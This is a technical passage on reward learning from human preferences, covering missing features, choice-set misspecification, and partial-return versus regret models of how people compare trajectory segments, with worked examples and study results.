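The robot can ask the person to teach it the missing feature. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020) introduced feature traces for this purpose. To teach the robot about distance from her body, the person starts with the robot's arm right beside her, where the feature is strongest, and moves it steadily away until the feature is close to zero. Each trace orders a series of states from high to low feature values, and the robot fits a function that preserves the order. The method assumes that the person knows which feature is missing, which is reasonable if she has just corrected the robot and knows what she was trying to fix. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) reports that learning the missing feature this way produced a reward that generalised better than one from a deep network trained directly on the raw state and the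 known features.

More recent work uses ordinary language. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), the robot revises its list of features in response to spoken or written corrections and uses demonstrations to set the weights, because language is good at conveying which features matter but demonstrations are better at conveying how much each one matters.

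Demonstrations can also fail to teach a robot how much a feature matters, even when the feature is in its hypothesis space. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee may concentrate on keeping the cup upright and pass a laptop at varying distances, even though she also wants to keep the coffee away from it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models this by giving each feature its own β, which represents the person's attention to it. Only the product of β and the weight affects the demonstrations, so a weight of 2 with half the attention predicts the same behaviour as a weight of 1 with full attention. If the attention is zero, every weight fits the demonstrations equally well, and the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the feature or just wasn't paying attention to it.

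The robot built by Merker and colleagues looks for features that vary more between demonstrations than they would if the person were controlling them. It judges this against simulated behaviour, after a language model has removed features irrelevant to the task. It then names the doubtful feature and asks for new demonstrations. A study with 12 people and a real arm measured the change in the true reward of the paths that the learned function selected, on a scale where 1 is the full range among the test paths. Demonstrations that followed an explanation raised the reward by 0.021. Unguided demonstrations lowered it by 0.018, and those given after watching the robot's current behaviour lowered it by 0.016. The differences are statistically significant but small. The gain came from both the explanation and a change in the learner, which gave extra weight to the named feature only when it had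 directed the person's attention to it. The explanation also always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether the robot could identify that feature from real people's demonstrations.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), from the same group, presents a less laborious way to ask. The robot keeps what it has learned about the well-taught features, discards what it has learned about the neglected ones, and chooses comparisons that will teach it about them. In simulation, this improved the learned reward by an average of 13.0 per cent over standard comparison learning after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten. The largest improvement, 30.8 per cent, came after four questions in one configuration with two neglected features. In a study with 12 people, both the choice of questions and an explanation of what to focus on improved the learned reward, though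 the researchers again supplied the correct list of neglected features.

Directing people's attention to a neglected feature can make it harder to learn how they balance it against the others. When simulated people attended only to that feature, their answers gave no information about this balance. With one neglected feature, performance peaked early and then declined. One human participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise the named feature over the rest.

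Both methods assume that the list of candidate features already contains the one the person cares about. They would have helped the coffee carrier with her laptop, but they would not have given the first robot arm a feature for distance from people.

For chatbots, the features are properties of a response, such as its humour. *FaST* (2025) notes that earlier feature-based reward models assume the relevant features are already known, whereas its method finds them automatically. A small language model then scores each response on each feature, and the learner fits the reward to the person's choices.

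### Options the person never had

The learner can also be wrong about the person's choice set, meaning the options they considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because it has flashy packaging and she doesn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both will infer that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. It can make this mistake even if its hypothesis space contains her real preferences.

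The denominator of the Boltzmann formula sums over the choice set, so adding or removing an option changes what every choice implies. Suppose a person wants to avoid lava, and the only routes open to her cross 6 or 8 squares of it. She takes the one with 6. The robot considers two hypotheses, that each square of lava subtracts a point from her reward or that each adds one, and β is 1. If the robot knows her real options, her choice favours the first hypothesis by about 7 to 1.

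Now suppose the robot assumes that she could have crossed 0, 2 or 6 squares. Her route then appears to be the worst available for someone who dislikes lava, who would choose it only about 0.2 per cent of the time. Someone who likes lava would choose it about 98 per cent of the time, so the robot wrongly favours the hypothesis that she likes lava by about 450 to 1. Situational confidence would not reveal the error, because her choice fits the wrong hypothesis extremely well.

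Freedman and colleagues tested several kinds of mismatch in four simulated grids, with simulated people who always picked the best option open to them. They measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real choice set. The median loss was zero for every kind, so most errors did no damage. The averages differed widely:

| What the robot assumed | Average loss |
|---|---|
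| Only some of the person's options, including the best one | 0.04 |
| All the person's options and some extra ones, none of them better | −0.04 |
| All the person's options and some extra ones, including a better one | 0.23 |
| Only some of the person's options, and some extra ones including a better one | 2.06 |

The worst single loss, 24.7, was in the last group, the only one in which the person's choice can be the worst option on the robot's list, as in the lava example. The first two rows mirror each other because swapping the two choice sets turns a loss into an equal gain. The expected loss is provably zero whenever the person would choose the same option from either set and each swap is equally likely.

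They advise assuming too many options rather than too few. In the lava example, adding the route with 8 squares to the robot's list reduces the odds in favour of the wrong hypothesis from 450:1 to 55:1, but the robot still concludes that she likes lava. And in the peanut shopper example, the robot had assumed too many options. A longer list protects against the most extreme errors, but the robot still needs to find out which options the person noticed.

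Comparisons largely avoid the problem because the learner has a record of the two options it showed, but a person can still overlook part of an option.

### What large neural reward models change

A neural network doesn't need an engineer to list its features. It takes in the raw state, or the text of a prompt and response, and can represent a huge range of functions of that input. This helps when the input contains the right information but the engineer's formula for it is wrong. For example, a network could learn that people who want a cup close to the table want it lowered gently rather than dropped.

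A larger hypothesis space can include the right reward, but the learner may still not find it. If no demonstration shows what the person thinks about the laptop, neither a network nor a weighted sum can learn that preference from the demonstrations. A network's flexibility also makes a bad fit harder to detect. It could fit the push away from the body by assigning an unusually low reward to the spot where the push happened. Bobu and colleagues call this a fundamental problem with expressive hypothesis spaces, because there may always be some hypothesis that explains the input. They suggest collecting more human input, and more varied input, so that no single wrong hypothesis can explain all of it.

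Developers also end up with a small hypothesis space when they adapt a large model to one user. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) describes a network that learns features from many people's choices, then uses a few dozen comparisons to represent a new user's preferences as a weighted sum of those features. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) fixes the learned features in advance and fits a user's weights from 15 comparisons. In a test with 28 volunteers, they preferred the personalised responses to those of unmodified GPT-4o 67 per cent of the time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 57 to 77. So the learned features captured something useful about these volunteers' tastes. But because the features are fixed, more comparisons from a user can only refine the weights, and the model still can't represent a taste that no weighting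 of those features expresses.

Making a reward model more flexible doesn't help if its input lacks the relevant information. A language reward model usually sees only the prompt and response, so it must give the same score whenever both are the same. If annotators look up a restaurant's current opening hours and prefer the response that gets them right, the model can't reproduce their judgement for hours that have changed since its training. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) formally defines the reward as a function of the prompt and response, then adds structured features to the text. Extra features computed from the same text may make some patterns easier to learn, but they can't add facts that the text doesn't contain. The missing information may also be about the identity or circumstances of the person judging.

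Suppose the robot arm's reward network receives the positions of the arm, the table and the laptop, but not of the person, who sometimes sits on the left and sometimes on the right. She always prefers the path on the side away from her. If she sits on each side half the time, identical inputs come with opposite preferences, and the best Bradley-Terry fit gives both paths the same reward, as if she were indifferent. If she sits on the left for 90 per cent of the comparisons, the best fit gives the right-hand path a reward 2.2 points higher, and the robot will take that path even when she sits on the right. A larger network would not help, but even a small one could learn what she wants if a camera supplied her position.

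## Partial return and regret as models of how people compare

Even a learner that can consider the right reward function and has all the relevant facts needs a model of what people judge when they compare two segments. *SP3O* (Assmus, Zhang and Ying, 2026) notes that most work on learning from preferences assumes people judge by partial return. Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, which measures the quality of the decisions. The two assumptions can predict opposite choices for the same pair of segments. They also differ in how much a learner could infer from a person's choices, even with unlimited data.

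### Two scores for one segment

Both models put a score for each segment into the Bradley-Terry formula. For partial return, this gives

P(person picks A over B) = logistic(partial return of A − partial return of B).

In the regret model a lower score is better, so A and B swap places:

P(person picks A over B) = logistic(regret of B − regret of A).

If actions always have the intended effect, a segment's regret is

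regret = optimal value of the start − (partial return + optimal value of the end).

The optimal value of the start is the most reward the agent could have collected from there. The sum in brackets is the reward it did collect plus the most it can still collect. The difference is the reward the agent lost through its decisions.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal, and two segments both start five steps from the goal. In segment A the agent moves two steps closer, and in segment B it moves two steps farther away.

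| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal value of the start | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Optimal value of the end | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The partial returns are equal, so the partial return model predicts that people will pick A half the time. The regret model predicts that they will pick A 98 per cent of the time, because the logistic function of 4 is about 0.98. One can also calculate regret step by step. Each step away from the goal wastes 2 points, and B contains two such steps. The values of the states in between cancel out when the steps are added, so the formula needs only the values of the start and end states.

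The same difficulty arises whenever the reward stays constant until the end of a task. In chess, if only the result counts, every segment that stops before the end of the game has a partial return of 0, whether it contains a brilliant move or a blunder.

Partial return can also favour the worse behaviour. Knox and colleagues describe two cars near a brick wall. One is speeding towards the wall and is about to crash. The other starts out in danger of crashing and escapes with a scrape. Suppose the first car can no longer stop, and the reward is −100 for a crash and −5 for a scrape. The first car's partial return is 0 because it hasn't hit anything yet, and the second car's is −5, so the partial return model predicts that people will prefer the first car's driving more than 99 per cent of the time. But the first car's regret is 100, because it started out safe and is now certain to lose 100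 points. The second car's regret is 0 if a scrape was the best result it could still achieve. The regret model therefore predicts that people will almost always prefer the second car's driving.

### Good decisions and good luck

The formula for regret goes wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a lottery ticket costs 1 point and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying 100. Buying it loses 0.9 points on average, so the best decision is not to buy, and the optimal value beforehand is 0. If someone buys a ticket and wins, their partial return is 99 and their regret by the formula is 0 − 99 = −99. That is lower than the regret of 0 for not buying, so by the formula buying the ticket was better than the best decision.

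Knox and colleagues correct this by removing the effect of luck from each step. Luck is the difference between how well the step turned out and how well the action could have been expected to turn out:

luck = (reward received + optimal value of the next state) − value of the action.

For the winning ticket, luck is 99 − (−0.9) = 99.9, and adding this to the regret of −99 gives 0.9. For a losing ticket, the original formula gives a regret of 1 and luck is −1 − (−0.9) = −0.1, so the corrected regret is again 0.9. Buying the ticket was the same mistake in both cases. In general, the correction cancels the reward received and the value of the next state, leaving

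regret of a step = optimal value of the state − value of the action.

The regret of a step is the negated optimal advantage of its action, and the regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. A segment has a regret of 0 if it contains only best actions and a regret above 0 otherwise, regardless of the agent's luck.

If someone compares buying a winning ticket with not buying one, the corrected model predicts that they will choose the winning ticket only 29 per cent of the time. This is plausible if they are judging the decision, but not if they are saying which outcome they would rather have. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either, and that training or interface design can influence which one they judge.

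Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, treat the version that leaves luck in as a separate model, which they call change in expected return. It scores a segment by its partial return plus the optimal value of its end state, minus the optimal value of its start state. This includes the future, which partial return ignores, so the first car's score would reflect the trouble it is in. A winning ticket also raises the score, which it doesn't do under corrected regret.

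To test whether wording could steer people towards either model, researchers showed them a vehicle that had to reach a destination on a grid. Some squares contained tunnels that sent the vehicle to another tunnel at random. Ten people had to say which path "reflects better decision-making", to encourage judgements based on regret. Another ten had to say which path they would "prefer to start with", to encourage judgements based on change in expected return. Compared with a control group, neither question significantly shifted people's choices towards the intended model, and the second significantly shifted them towards regret. With groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect, but it gives engineers little reason to think they can choose which model people follow just by rewording the question.

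Collecting both kinds of judgement may have some value. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that choices based on partial return show that winning the lottery is better than losing it, while choices based on regret show that buying a ticket is a bad idea.

### What unlimited comparisons could reveal

Knox and colleagues also ask whether unlimited comparisons would let a learner recover a reward function with the same optimal policies as the person's. They imagine a dataset that contains every pair of segments of a given length, each compared infinitely many times by someone who follows the preference model exactly. The learner is given the preference model but not the reward function or the discount factor, and it may choose any reward function and discount factor that together minimise the cross-entropy loss. The preference model is identifiable if, for every task and segment length,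 every combination the learner could choose has exactly the same optimal policies as the true one, even if the reward values or discount factor differ.

They prove that the regret model is identifiable. The argument runs as follows:

1. The loss is at its minimum only if the learner's reward function and discount factor reproduce every choice probability exactly.
2. The probabilities rank all the segments by regret, because the segment with lower regret wins more than half the time.
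3. The segments at the top of this ranking have a regret of 0, so they are the ones that contain only best actions.
4. Every best action appears in at least one of these segments, and no other action does. The ranking therefore reveals which actions are best in each state.
5. A policy is optimal if it uses only best actions, so the learner has recovered the optimal policies.

The proof works for any rule that favours lower regret and gives ties a probability of 0.5, not just the logistic function. This includes a rule under which people never make a mistake.

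### Where partial return leaves the best action unknown

The partial return model isn't identifiable in general, partly because identifying the reward function may require people to make mistakes. Suppose an agent can take a safe option worth 0 points or a gamble with equal chances of winning 11 and losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 points on average, so it is the better choice. If the prize were 9 instead of 11, the gamble would be worth −0.5 and the safe option would be better. But someone who always picks the segment with the higher partial return will prefer winning to the safe option, and the safe option to losing, whether the prize is 11 or 9, so the learner cannot tell from their choices which action is best.

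If someone always prefers the segment with lower regret, their choices show whether the gamble or the safe option is better. When the prize is 11, they prefer the gamble even if they see it lose. When the prize is 9, they prefer the safe option even to a gamble that wins. If they instead always prefer the segment with higher partial return, their choices show only the order of the outcomes, which isn't enough to identify the best action because that depends on how far apart the outcomes are.

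Human error can fill this gap, but only if it follows the assumed rule. Under the Bradley-Terry model, people would mistakenly choose the safe option over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000. The learner would need thousands of comparisons of the same pair to detect the difference. If all the amounts were a tenth as large, people would make these mistakes 25 and 29 per cent of the time, respectively, and several hundred comparisons would be enough. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on a specific pattern of noise "an undesirable crutch". Because the learner relies on errors, it may learn less from a very consistent person than from an erratic one.

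The problem can arise even when nothing in the task is random. Suppose a robot can leave a building through a window and lose 10 points, or take two steps along a corridor and out of a door, losing the same number of points on each step. If it loses 1 point per step, the door is the better way out. If it loses 6 per step, it loses 12 in total and the window is better. But a person who compares single steps by partial return, and never makes a mistake, prefers a step towards the door to the window in both cases. Knox and colleagues show how to construct a similar example for segments of any fixed length.

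The partial return model also has trouble with tasks that can end early, and here human error doesn't help. In the task where the agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches the goal, adding 2 points to the reward for every step means that the agent earns 1 point per step and does best by never reaching the goal. Yet the partial returns of any two segments of equal length rise by the same amount, so the difference between them doesn't change and the model predicts exactly the same choices under both reward functions. The regret model can distinguish the two, because moving towards the goal is a good decision under the original reward function and a mistake under the altered one.

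Adding a constant to the reward is harmless if every episode lasts equally long, which may partly explain why researchers often give their tasks a fixed length. Another solution is to include steps after the task has ended, with a reward fixed at 0. Suppose one segment contains a move that reaches the goal and then one of these extra steps, while another contains two ordinary moves. Adding 2 points to each move raises the first partial return by 2 and the second by 4, so the change affects the predicted choice. *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, by Knox and colleagues, therefore limits the objection to cases where the two segments are equally long and don't include steps after the end. Such cases are typical, and the paper reports that the partial return model performed catastrophically in its grid worlds without such a fix.

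Finally, if segments contain a single step, choices based on partial return carry no information about the discount factor. Suppose an agent can take 1 point now, or wait and take 3 points on the next step. Waiting is worth 2.7 points with a discount factor of 0.9, but only 0.6 with a discount factor of 0.2, so the agent should wait in the first case and take the point now in the second. A person who judges single steps by partial return compares 1 point with 0 in both cases, so their choices don't depend on the discount factor. Under the regret model, their choices do depend on it, because taking the point immediately has a regret of 1.7 in the first case and 0 in the second.

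### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem about regret assumes ideal data. In a ten-by-ten grid, Knox and colleagues counted nearly 30 million pairs of three-step segments, far more than people could label even once. Real learners have to generalise from a small sample, and identifiability doesn't guarantee that they will generalise well. The theorem also lets the learner consider every possible reward function, so it guarantees nothing if a feature is missing. The learner doesn't have to know the discount factor in advance, but the proof assumes that people discount the future by the same factor at every step, and psychologists and economists have found that people typically don't.

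The theorem also assumes that people can recognise optimal behaviour. This is reasonable for a short route on a simple map, but less so for a chess position or a medical treatment plan. Knox and colleagues deliberately gave people a task in which the best route was hard to see, and the regret model still predicted people's choices better than partial return did.

Even if all of these conditions hold, the learner recovers only the optimal policies for the environment where people made the comparisons, and may not recover a reward function that works anywhere else. In the earlier three-by-three grid, every move loses 1 point and the goal is in the top right corner. A second reward function could give 0 for a best move, −1 for bumping into the outer wall and −2 for moving away from the goal, which are the optimal advantages under the original function. Every segment has the same regret under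 both functions, so if people judge by regret, the learner cannot determine which one is right from comparisons made in this grid.

Suppose someone then builds two walls, blocking the moves up and right from the centre square. The shortest way from the centre to the goal is now down, right, up and up. Under the original reward function, an agent in the centre should take that route, losing 4 points. Under the second function, it would lose 2 points on the same route, because moving down used to be a mistake. But it could push against the new wall above it forever without losing any points, because moving up used to be one of the best moves. An agent trained on this function would never reach the goal.

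Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) show in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* that if a learner assumes partial return when people actually judge by regret, it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage function. More generally, *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) notes that multiple reward functions can usually explain the same feedback.

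Partial return can be more informative than regret in this respect. If people actually compared single moves by partial return, with errors that followed the Bradley-Terry model, their choices would reveal the difference between any two rewards. The learner would find that all moves in the grid have the same reward and would reject the second function. Only the constant would remain unknown, and it is crucial in a task that can end early. Comparisons based on regret reveal which decisions are best in a particular environment, but they reveal less about the underlying rewards than these comparisons would.

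### People who are wrong about the environment

Regret depends on what the best continuation would be, so it mixes what people want with what they believe about the world. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) illustrates this with a robot on a grid that has to reach a treasure to its right quickly. In one segment the robot moves one step to the left edge, and in another it moves two steps towards the treasure. A person prefers the first segment because she wrongly believes that the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left would reappear on the right. A learner given the real layout will infer that she values the left edge itself highly if it assumes that she also knows the layout and judges by regret.

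Marklund and Van Roy suggest a different score, the bootstrapped return:

score = partial return + the person's own estimate of the end state's value.

The learner fits the reward function and the person's estimates separately, without assuming the estimates are correct. It can separate them because the estimate counts only once, at the end of the segment, while rewards count at every step. If two segments end in the same state, the estimate cancels out and the choice depends only on the rewards. In the treasure example, the learner can attribute the person's choice to an inflated estimate for the left edge rather than to a reward for being there.

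They tested this with two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that the robot could pass through the walls and emerge on the other side. The two made different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward function from each. With rewards ranging from 0 to 1, it needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the error to 0.1. Learning was faster when the compared segments ended in the same state. The experiment shows that the method can work when people choose exactly as the bootstrapped model assumes, as the simulated people did. It didn't test whether real people choose that way.

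Marklund and Van Roy find that bootstrapped return also fails to guarantee the right reward function if people's choices follow regret calculated from false beliefs. The two scores can lead to opposite predictions even when everyone's beliefs are correct. Suppose each step costs 1 point, and compare an agent that starts ten steps from the goal and moves two steps closer with one that starts two steps from the goal and moves two steps away. Their bootstrapped returns are −10 and −6, so that model predicts that people will choose the second agent 98 per cent of the time. Their regrets are 0 and 4, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first agent 98 per cent of the time. The second agent has the higher bootstrapped return because it ends closer to the goal, but regret also accounts for where each agent started.

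A later paper, *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), adopts the bootstrapped model. Assmus and colleagues use a variant of it. They object that people may not know the optimal policy, so they assume only that people can roughly predict how the agent they are watching would continue. Under this model, someone who sees a clumsy robot approach a fragile vase may rate it lower because they expect it to stay clumsy, even if a perfect robot could still avoid the vase.

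A learner that assumes people judge by regret can also be misled if they actually judge by partial return. Marklund and Van Roy imagine an agent that is in either a good state or a bad one. Suppose each step spent staying in the good state gives a reward of -0.1, leaving it gives 0, and every action in the bad state gives -1. Staying is better in the long run, but a person who compares single steps by partial return will tend to prefer leaving because its immediate reward is higher. A learner that assumes regret will infer that leaving is the better decision, and its agent will move to the bad state.

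### When the two models agree

Partial return is much easier to use than regret, because the learner only has to add up rewards. To calculate regret, it also needs optimal values, which change whenever it adjusts the reward function, so in principle it would have to solve the task again each time. Knox and colleagues avoid this by preparing a set of policies and recording how much of each feature every policy collects from each state. For any set of feature weights, the learner can then quickly calculate each policy's return and use roughly the highest one as an estimate of the optimal value. The estimate may be poor if none of the prepared policies performs well under the reward function, and choosing suitable policies is harder in complex tasks.

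The two models make identical predictions if actions always have the intended effect and both segments start in the same state and continue until the task ends. The value of the start is then the same for both segments and the value of the end is 0, so the difference in regret equals the difference in partial return. For example, if one complete route to the goal takes four moves and another from the same square takes six, both models predict that people will choose the shorter route 88 per cent of the time. The predictions also match if the segments stop earlier but end in the same state, because the value of the end then cancels.

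A comparison between two chatbot responses to the same prompt fits this description if the conversation ends there. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues observe that most preference training for language models treats each response as a single-step decision, which effectively removes the difference between the partial return and regret models. The difference returns in longer conversations. If a user asks for help with a vague problem, a clarifying question may be less useful at first than a guess but lead to a much better answer on the next turn. A person judging only the immediate result would choose the guess, but might choose the question if they were judging the decision.

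## What people's comparisons show, and what follows from assuming the wrong model

The case for regret so far rests on examples and proofs, which can't establish how people judge segments. To find out, Knox and colleagues taught people a delivery game with known rewards and tested how well regret and partial return predicted their choices. Regret did better, though neither did very well.

### The delivery game

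The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small jobs. Each steered a van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50, and either ended the game. Every other move cost 1 dollar on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins on some squares gave back 1 dollar, and roadblocks cost 1 dollar more. The instructions told participants to aim for the best financial result, but the dollars were only points, and everyone received the same $5 for taking part.

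After some practice, each person saw 40 to 50 pairs of segments of up to three moves and answered "left", "right", "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. Of the 143 participants, they excluded 58 for poor scores on a test of the rules and another 35 for preferring a segment that hit a sheep to one that didn't. This left 1,812 answers from 50 people.

The two models often disagree in this game. Suppose a van crosses three squares of brick and stops one move short of the destination. It loses 6 dollars but can still collect 50. A second van starts from the same square and drives three squares in the wrong direction on ordinary road. It loses only 3 dollars, but the most it can still earn is 41, because it has to drive back and then cross the brick. The partial return model favours the second van, because its partial return is −3 and the first van's is −6.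 The regret model favours the first van, which has a regret of 0, compared with 6 for the second.

To compare the models, the researchers gave each one the true rewards, let it rescale them to suit how consistent people were, and measured its cross-entropy loss on answers held back from the fitting. A loss converts into a typical probability, the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to people's actual answers:

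| Model | Loss | Typical probability of the actual answer |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 0.693 | 50.0% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 53.8% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56.4% |
| Regret with its three parts weighted freely | 0.548 | 57.8% |

Compared with guessing, regret reduces the loss about 1.6 times as much as partial return does. The probabilities are low partly because people are inconsistent, and partly because an answer of "same" counts as half a choice for each segment, and no model can do better than guessing on those answers. The gap between the models is small for any one answer, but if all the answers were independent, the whole dataset would be about 10³⁷ times as probable under regret as under partial return. Answers from the same person aren't independent, so this figure overstates the evidence, but chance is still an unlikely explanation for the gap.

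Knox and colleagues also checked whether a segment's start and end affect preferences apart from its partial return. They separately analyzed pairs whose partial returns differed by exactly 1 dollar and by exactly 2, so that partial return couldn't explain any variation in the answers within each group. In both groups, people tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's prospects more, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3 (p < 0.0001).

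For the last row of the table, the researchers fitted the weights of regret's three parts to the data. Partial return got a weight of 1, the value of the end state 0.94 and the value of the start state −0.53, whereas the regret model would make these 1, 1 and −1. People therefore took almost full account of where a segment ended, but gave where it started only about half the weight that regret does. This puts them roughly halfway between regret and the bootstrapped return of Marklund and Van Roy, which leaves out the start. For the two vans above, the fitted weights predict that people would choose the shortcut 87 per cent of the time.

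Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, a common way to allow for careless participants, improved none of the models.

### Learning from the participants' answers

A model that predicts choices better doesn't necessarily produce a better reward function. Knox and colleagues tested this by splitting the answers into equal batches, learning a reward function from each batch under each model, and finding the best policy for each reward function. They scored the policies by the true rewards, on a scale where moving at random scores 0 and the best possible policy scores 1, and called anything above 0.9 near-optimal.

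With about 180 answers or more, both models always produced near-optimal policies, though the regret model's were usually slightly better. With about 90, 36 or 18 answers, the regret model produced near-optimal policies more often. The differences in return were significant at 90 and 36 answers (p < 0.01) but not at 18 (p = 0.076). The freely weighted model fitted the answers best, but the regret model matched or beat it at every batch size.

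The partial return learner did this well only because the researchers had gathered extra data to help it. They began with 1,437 answers, which nearly always compared segments with the same number of moves before the game ended. Trained on these answers, the regret learner scored 0.999 and the partial return learner scored −12.7, far worse than moving at random. The cause was the undetectable constant described earlier, which can make never finishing the game seem better. The researchers then gathered pairs in which one segment reached an end early and earned no reward afterwards. When they later removed only these pairs from the full dataset, the partial return learner's score fell back to −12.7.

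The learned reward functions also worked when Knox and colleagues tried them in 100 random grids with the same rewards in different places. The two models performed about equally well at four of the batch sizes. Regret did better at the rest, including two where partial return failed to reach near-optimal performance about twice as often. Regret-based choices don't generally determine a reward function that works in other environments, but here the learner had only six features to weigh, which rules out many of the misleading alternatives.

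Simulated people allowed a cleaner comparison, because each model could learn from choices that followed it exactly. With 10 comparisons, the regret model reached near-optimal performance in 66 of 100 random grids and the partial return model in 52. With 3,000 comparisons, the figures were 96 and 91. The researchers also had each model learn from choices generated by the other. Wrongly assuming regret did more harm than wrongly assuming partial return.

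Learning with regret also took longer, and the loss sometimes rose sharply, so the researchers kept the best reward function found during training instead of the last one.

### How much the study can support

All the human evidence comes from one small game with no randomness, so it can't show whether people judge the decision itself or an outcome that depended on luck. Knox and colleagues also chose many of the pairs because the models disagree on them. This was a sensible way to tell the models apart, but the difference in fit would probably be smaller for randomly chosen pairs.

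The researchers had to tell participants what to value in order to calculate their regret. But someone trying to maximise a stated sum of money may judge differently from someone deciding how a robot should behave in her kitchen. The exclusions could also favour the regret model, which assumes that people understand the game well. Nearly two thirds of the participants failed one of the checks, and those who remained understood the game unusually well.

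The practice rounds may also have influenced people's comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they followed the 2022 procedure to teach the game in their own first experiment. In their practice rounds, everyone saw both the score for a route and its "opportunity cost", which is its regret. If the 2022 participants saw the same display, they had practised thinking about regret before they compared segments. The control group in the next experiment had the same training, so its tendency to follow regret doesn't show whether the training had an influence.

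The study gives good evidence that partial return leaves out something people care about. It gives weaker evidence that regret is the right replacement, because people discounted the start of a segment and the freely weighted model fitted better.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Learners that assume people judge by partial return have worked very well, which is puzzling if people don't judge that way. In 2023, Knox and colleagues proposed an explanation based on what such a learner finds when people judge by regret.

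The partial return model and the regret model both score a segment by adding up one number per step, rewards in the first and optimal advantages in the second. Fitting the partial return model to choices that follow the regret model therefore produces approximate optimal advantages, which the learner then treats as rewards.

In the three-by-three grid, the optimal advantages were 0 for a best move, −1 for bumping into the outer wall and −2 for moving away from the goal. The action with the highest optimal advantage in a state is by definition a best action, so an agent can choose it without planning. Knox and colleagues call this acting greedily.

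An agent that treats the numbers as rewards also behaves well, provided they are exact. No action earns more than 0, so the most the agent can collect from any state is 0, and it collects that only by always taking a best action. The optimal policies are therefore the same as under the true reward function. The agent's discount factor doesn't change them, because the best possible future is worth 0 however heavily the agent discounts it.

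These rewards are even easier to learn from than the true ones. An agent exploring the grid under the true reward function loses 1 point whichever way it moves, and has to reach the goal several times before it can work out which moves were good. With optimal advantages as rewards, it loses 2 points as soon as it makes a bad move. Researchers call this reward shaping. Knox and colleagues compared learning speeds in 100 small grids. A standard trial-and-error learner improved faster with advantages learned from 100,000 simulated comparisons than with the true rewards, and fastest with the exact advantages.

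Errors in the learned numbers cause problems, and the most serious error is the undetectable constant. Suppose the learned numbers are all 2 points too high, so that a best move earns 2, bumping into the wall earns 1 and moving away earns 0. A greedy agent still goes straight to the goal, because 2 is still the highest number. But an agent that adds up rewards collects only 8 points by going from the bottom left corner to the goal, where the episode ends. It can collect more by bumping into the wall forever, which earns 1 point per move.

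In general, if some loop (a path that returns to the state where it began) has a positive total, an agent that doesn't discount will go round it forever. If every loop has a negative total, the agent will end the episode even in a task where it should carry on, such as a patrol. Knox and colleagues trained agents in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids and compared acting greedily on the numbers with treating them as rewards. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of those the sign of the best loop's total correctly predicted which would do better.

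There are two ways to reduce the problem:

- **Shift the numbers.** The engineer can subtract a constant in each state so that the best action there earns exactly 0. This removed the difference between the two methods in all 90 grids. But if people actually judge by partial return, the shift can change which policy is best, so Knox and colleagues advise against it.
- **Add steps after the end.** This is the remedy described earlier for partial return. It moved the best number in each state closer to 0, although not all the way, and it doesn't require the engineer to know which model people follow.

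In the version published in 2024, Knox and colleagues state the condition more firmly. They say that in tasks that can end at different times, the partial return assumption works only with this uncommon change to the data. The partial return learner's score of −12.7 on real people's answers is consistent with that conclusion.

This explanation for the standard method's success is plausible but incomplete. The simulated people in these experiments followed regret exactly, whereas the real participants gave the start of a segment only half its weight. If real people compare segments with different starts, no set of optimal advantages will fully explain their choices. The learner may then compensate by rewarding the agent for being in a good position, which could encourage it to stay there. The explanation also applies only while the environment stays the same.

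### Learning a policy without a reward function

If people's comparisons reveal optimal advantages, an engineer can skip the reward function and have the agent choose the action with the highest advantage. Knox and colleagues recommend this over treating the advantages as rewards, because it is simpler, needs no further training and isn't affected by a constant error in the advantages.

In 2023, Joey Hejna and colleagues derived contrastive preference learning from the regret model. This method learns the policy directly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that this avoids modeling new optimal values every time the learner changes its reward function.

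The method relies on a property of the Boltzmann formula. If a policy follows it, the logarithm of an action's probability is β times its value, minus a term that is the same for every action in that state. With a small bonus for keeping its options open, an optimal policy has exactly this form, and the shared term is β times the optimal value of the state. Dividing the log-probability by β therefore gives the optimal advantage, in a slightly softened version that includes the bonus. The learner can then rewrite the regret model without mentioning rewards or values:

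P(person picks A over B) = logistic((sum of log-probabilities of the actions in A − the same sum for B) / β).

Suppose β is 1, and the current policy would take each of the two actions in segment A with probability 0.8 and each of the two in segment B with probability 0.2. The sums differ by 2 × log 4, or about 2.8, so the model predicts that the person will pick A 94 per cent of the time. If she picks B, the learner adjusts the policy to make B's actions more likely and A's less likely.

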